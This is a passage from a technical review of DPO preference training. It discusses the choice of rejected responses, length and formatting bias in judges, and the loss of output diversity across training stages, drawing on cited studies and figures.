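In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only which model wrote the rejected responses in programming and mathematics. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on a stronger model's solutions, then used DPO with verified correct solutions as the chosen responses and verified wrong ones as the rejected responses.

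In programming, wrong solutions from smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the trained model's own failures, which are commonly used, in all 18 combinations tested. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own type of failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of solutions that passed the tests from 59.7% to 63.3%. Mixtures of the two gave results in between. The smaller models also used 0.9% to about 50% of the computation.

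The researchers think a strong model's own failures are often too close to the right answer. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. DPO can contrast a program that returns the smallest number with the correct program. But a program that returns the largest number, or zero if every number is negative, is mostly right, and lowering its probability may also lower the probability of the code it gets right.

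To test this, the team generated eight candidates per prompt and selected wrong programs that the trained model considered either likely or unlikely. Both groups passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the unlikely programs led to a score of 63.1% and the likely ones to 61.9%. However, a rejected response still needs some connection to the task. For the three largest models, random gibberish gave almost no improvement over further fine-tuning on the correct solutions. Wrong programs written for other prompts did better than gibberish at every model size.

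Pan and colleagues benefited from using the model's own rejected responses, which seems to conflict with this result, but they added only a small share of them to chat data from other models. Cai and colleagues replaced the entire set after training the model to imitate correct programs. Neither result justifies a general rule that a model's own failures are the best or worst ones to reject.

### One pair of models or many

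Using a small model for every rejected response also has a risk. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that skips the judge and always chooses a larger model's response over a smaller one's. The delta learning hypothesis is that DPO can learn from the difference in quality even if the larger model is no stronger than the one being trained. Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the chosen response suggests that this difference alone is not enough.

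With one fixed pair of models, style can predict the label. If the larger model uses headings in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, guessing the label from headings alone succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For shares of 80% and 30%, this is 75%. Headings can predict the label within each subject even when they don't predict it across the whole dataset. This happens if the larger model uses headings more often in mathematics and the smaller model uses them more often in programming, by the same margin.

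One study regenerated an existing dataset with fixed pairs and compared it with the original, which used many models and an AI judge. The original raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. The two datasets differ in both the number of models and the judging, but adding more models without a judge also recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

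Cai and colleagues' pairs have the same weakness, since the stronger model wrote all the chosen programs. But it also wrote them when the rejected programs were the trained model's own failures, so this weakness doesn't explain the advantage of smaller models. Cai and colleagues' tests also guaranteed that every chosen program was correct, while in the fixed-pair method the larger model's response is only assumed to be better.

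### Length and style

A higher win rate can come partly from longer answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved its chat score mainly by writing more. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better when scores were adjusted for style. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably train better policies.

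Length explains little of the gain that Xiao and colleagues got with five samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ordinary win rate rose by 23.6 points, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 21.5. But controlling for length doesn't remove a judge's preference for headings or a confident tone, so developers need to measure those features separately. Because longer answers have more room for formatting, *BA-DPO* (2026) compares formatting rates as if the trained and starting models wrote answers of the same lengths. Otherwise, a trained model could appear to use less formatting only because its answers were shorter.

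### Why outputs become less varied

A model can also win more comparisons while giving nearly the same answer every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss of variety to raters' taste for familiar text. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus α times the log-probability of the response under the starting model. The optimal policy is then

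$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. If two jokes are equally good but one was three times as likely as the other, it becomes nine times as likely. If α were zero, it would stay three times as likely.

The evidence for this taste comes from human ratings of 6,874 response pairs in the HelpSteer dataset. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people gave higher helpfulness ratings to the more predictable one. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values use the average log-probability per token, so they can't go directly into the formula for a whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality, since a clear answer may be both more predictable and more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is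 often defective, which could explain some of the effect.

AI raters may have a similar preference for text they find predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes earlier evidence that this preference explains why a model appears to favor its own writing. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge.

Variety can fall even if raters don't prefer familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss to the drift penalty used in preference training, which it argues gives majority opinions too much weight. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another and the starting model writes both equally often, the optimal policy with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 writes the majority's choice 98% of the time.

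Not all of the loss of variety comes from preference data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training Olmo 3. The table shows the change as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
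|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Fine-tuning removed the most variety in both versions, especially in Think, which learned from only two teacher models. The researchers suggest that DPO removed less variety from Think because little was left. But DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left, about 11% in Think compared with 37% in Instruct, so the difference in preference data may also have contributed. The two versions had different fine-tuning data too, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

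Some lost variety is welcome because wrong answers also vary. When only correct answers were counted, the drop in variety was 83% as large as the overall drop on an instruction-following test, but only 38% as large on a programming test. In creative writing, both final versions lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time, so the win rate alone would not have revealed the loss. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety toward the target, depending on the model and the data.

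### Choosing pairs that preserve variety

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and changed only which responses they paired. They split each pool into high- and low-scoring responses, then used the most unusual high-scoring response as the chosen one and the most ordinary low-scoring response as the rejected one. Training on these pairs made rare good answers more likely and common bad ones less likely.

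In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before this training, the model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. When training used fresh samples throughout, the new pairs produced up to 45.6% more variety than ordinary DPO, with better quality scores. In a story task, they produced up to 74.6% more variety, with similar win rates. Ordinary DPO lost more variety with fresh samples than with a fixed dataset, perhaps because each narrower policy then supplied the next round's candidates. But both tasks were unusually easy to diversify, because any correctly formatted person counted as equally good and each story was only a list of five keywords.

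A varied pool doesn't help if the selected pairs are all alike. *DIVE* (2025) reports that the variety of the trained model's outputs depended more on the variety of the selected examples than on that of the whole pool. Its method first removes extreme outliers so that it doesn't select bad answers just because they are unusual.

Candidates can also vary in the values they express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared ordinary random samples with sets of responses that one model wrote to differ from each other. The varied responses helped all four training methods tested, including DPO, learn any of four sets of values. The trained policy's own output won't necessarily vary, because a policy that learns one group's values from varied candidates may then express those values every time.

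Some of the original variety also survives training. *Verbalized Sampling* made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the loss of variety alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which restored almost no variety.

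### Would human raters give the same results?

The decline that Xiao and colleagues found with large pools matters mainly for automated scoring, because it is impractical to have people score 200 long answers per prompt. A person can rank five answers, and the usual method of pairing the best answer with the worst worked well at that size. Human raters might also avoid some of the problems with large pools, because they wouldn't make every mistake that leads a reward model to rank a response last.

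The poor results for close pairs probably carry over to human raters. In the automated experiments, the model learned little from pairs of two high-scoring responses, even though the chosen response always had the higher score. Human raters would also mislabel some of those pairs.

The importance of the chosen response should carry over too, but raters decide what counts as quality. If DPO works much like imitation of the chosen responses, a rater who regularly picks padded answers will do more damage than one who is careless about which bad answer to reject. Automated scores aren't a reliable substitute for raters. Djuhera and colleagues, whose reward model disagreed with many recorded choices, found that filtering on its scores alone wasn't enough. They built a better training set by also considering prompt quality and task type.

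The tests also limit these conclusions. Xiao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used reward models to build their pairs and mostly an AI judge to compare the results, so a preference shared by the reward model and the judge would look like an improvement. The programming results are less exposed to this problem because running a program shows whether it works, but they don't cover tone, advice or fiction. On variety, human ratings show a preference for familiar text, but the effect of that preference on a trained policy was calculated from a formula. The experiment on candidates with different values also used an AI judge. Its researchers argue that the judge's errors shouldn't affect the comparison between ordinary and varied candidates, which is reasonable if the judge is equally accurate on both.
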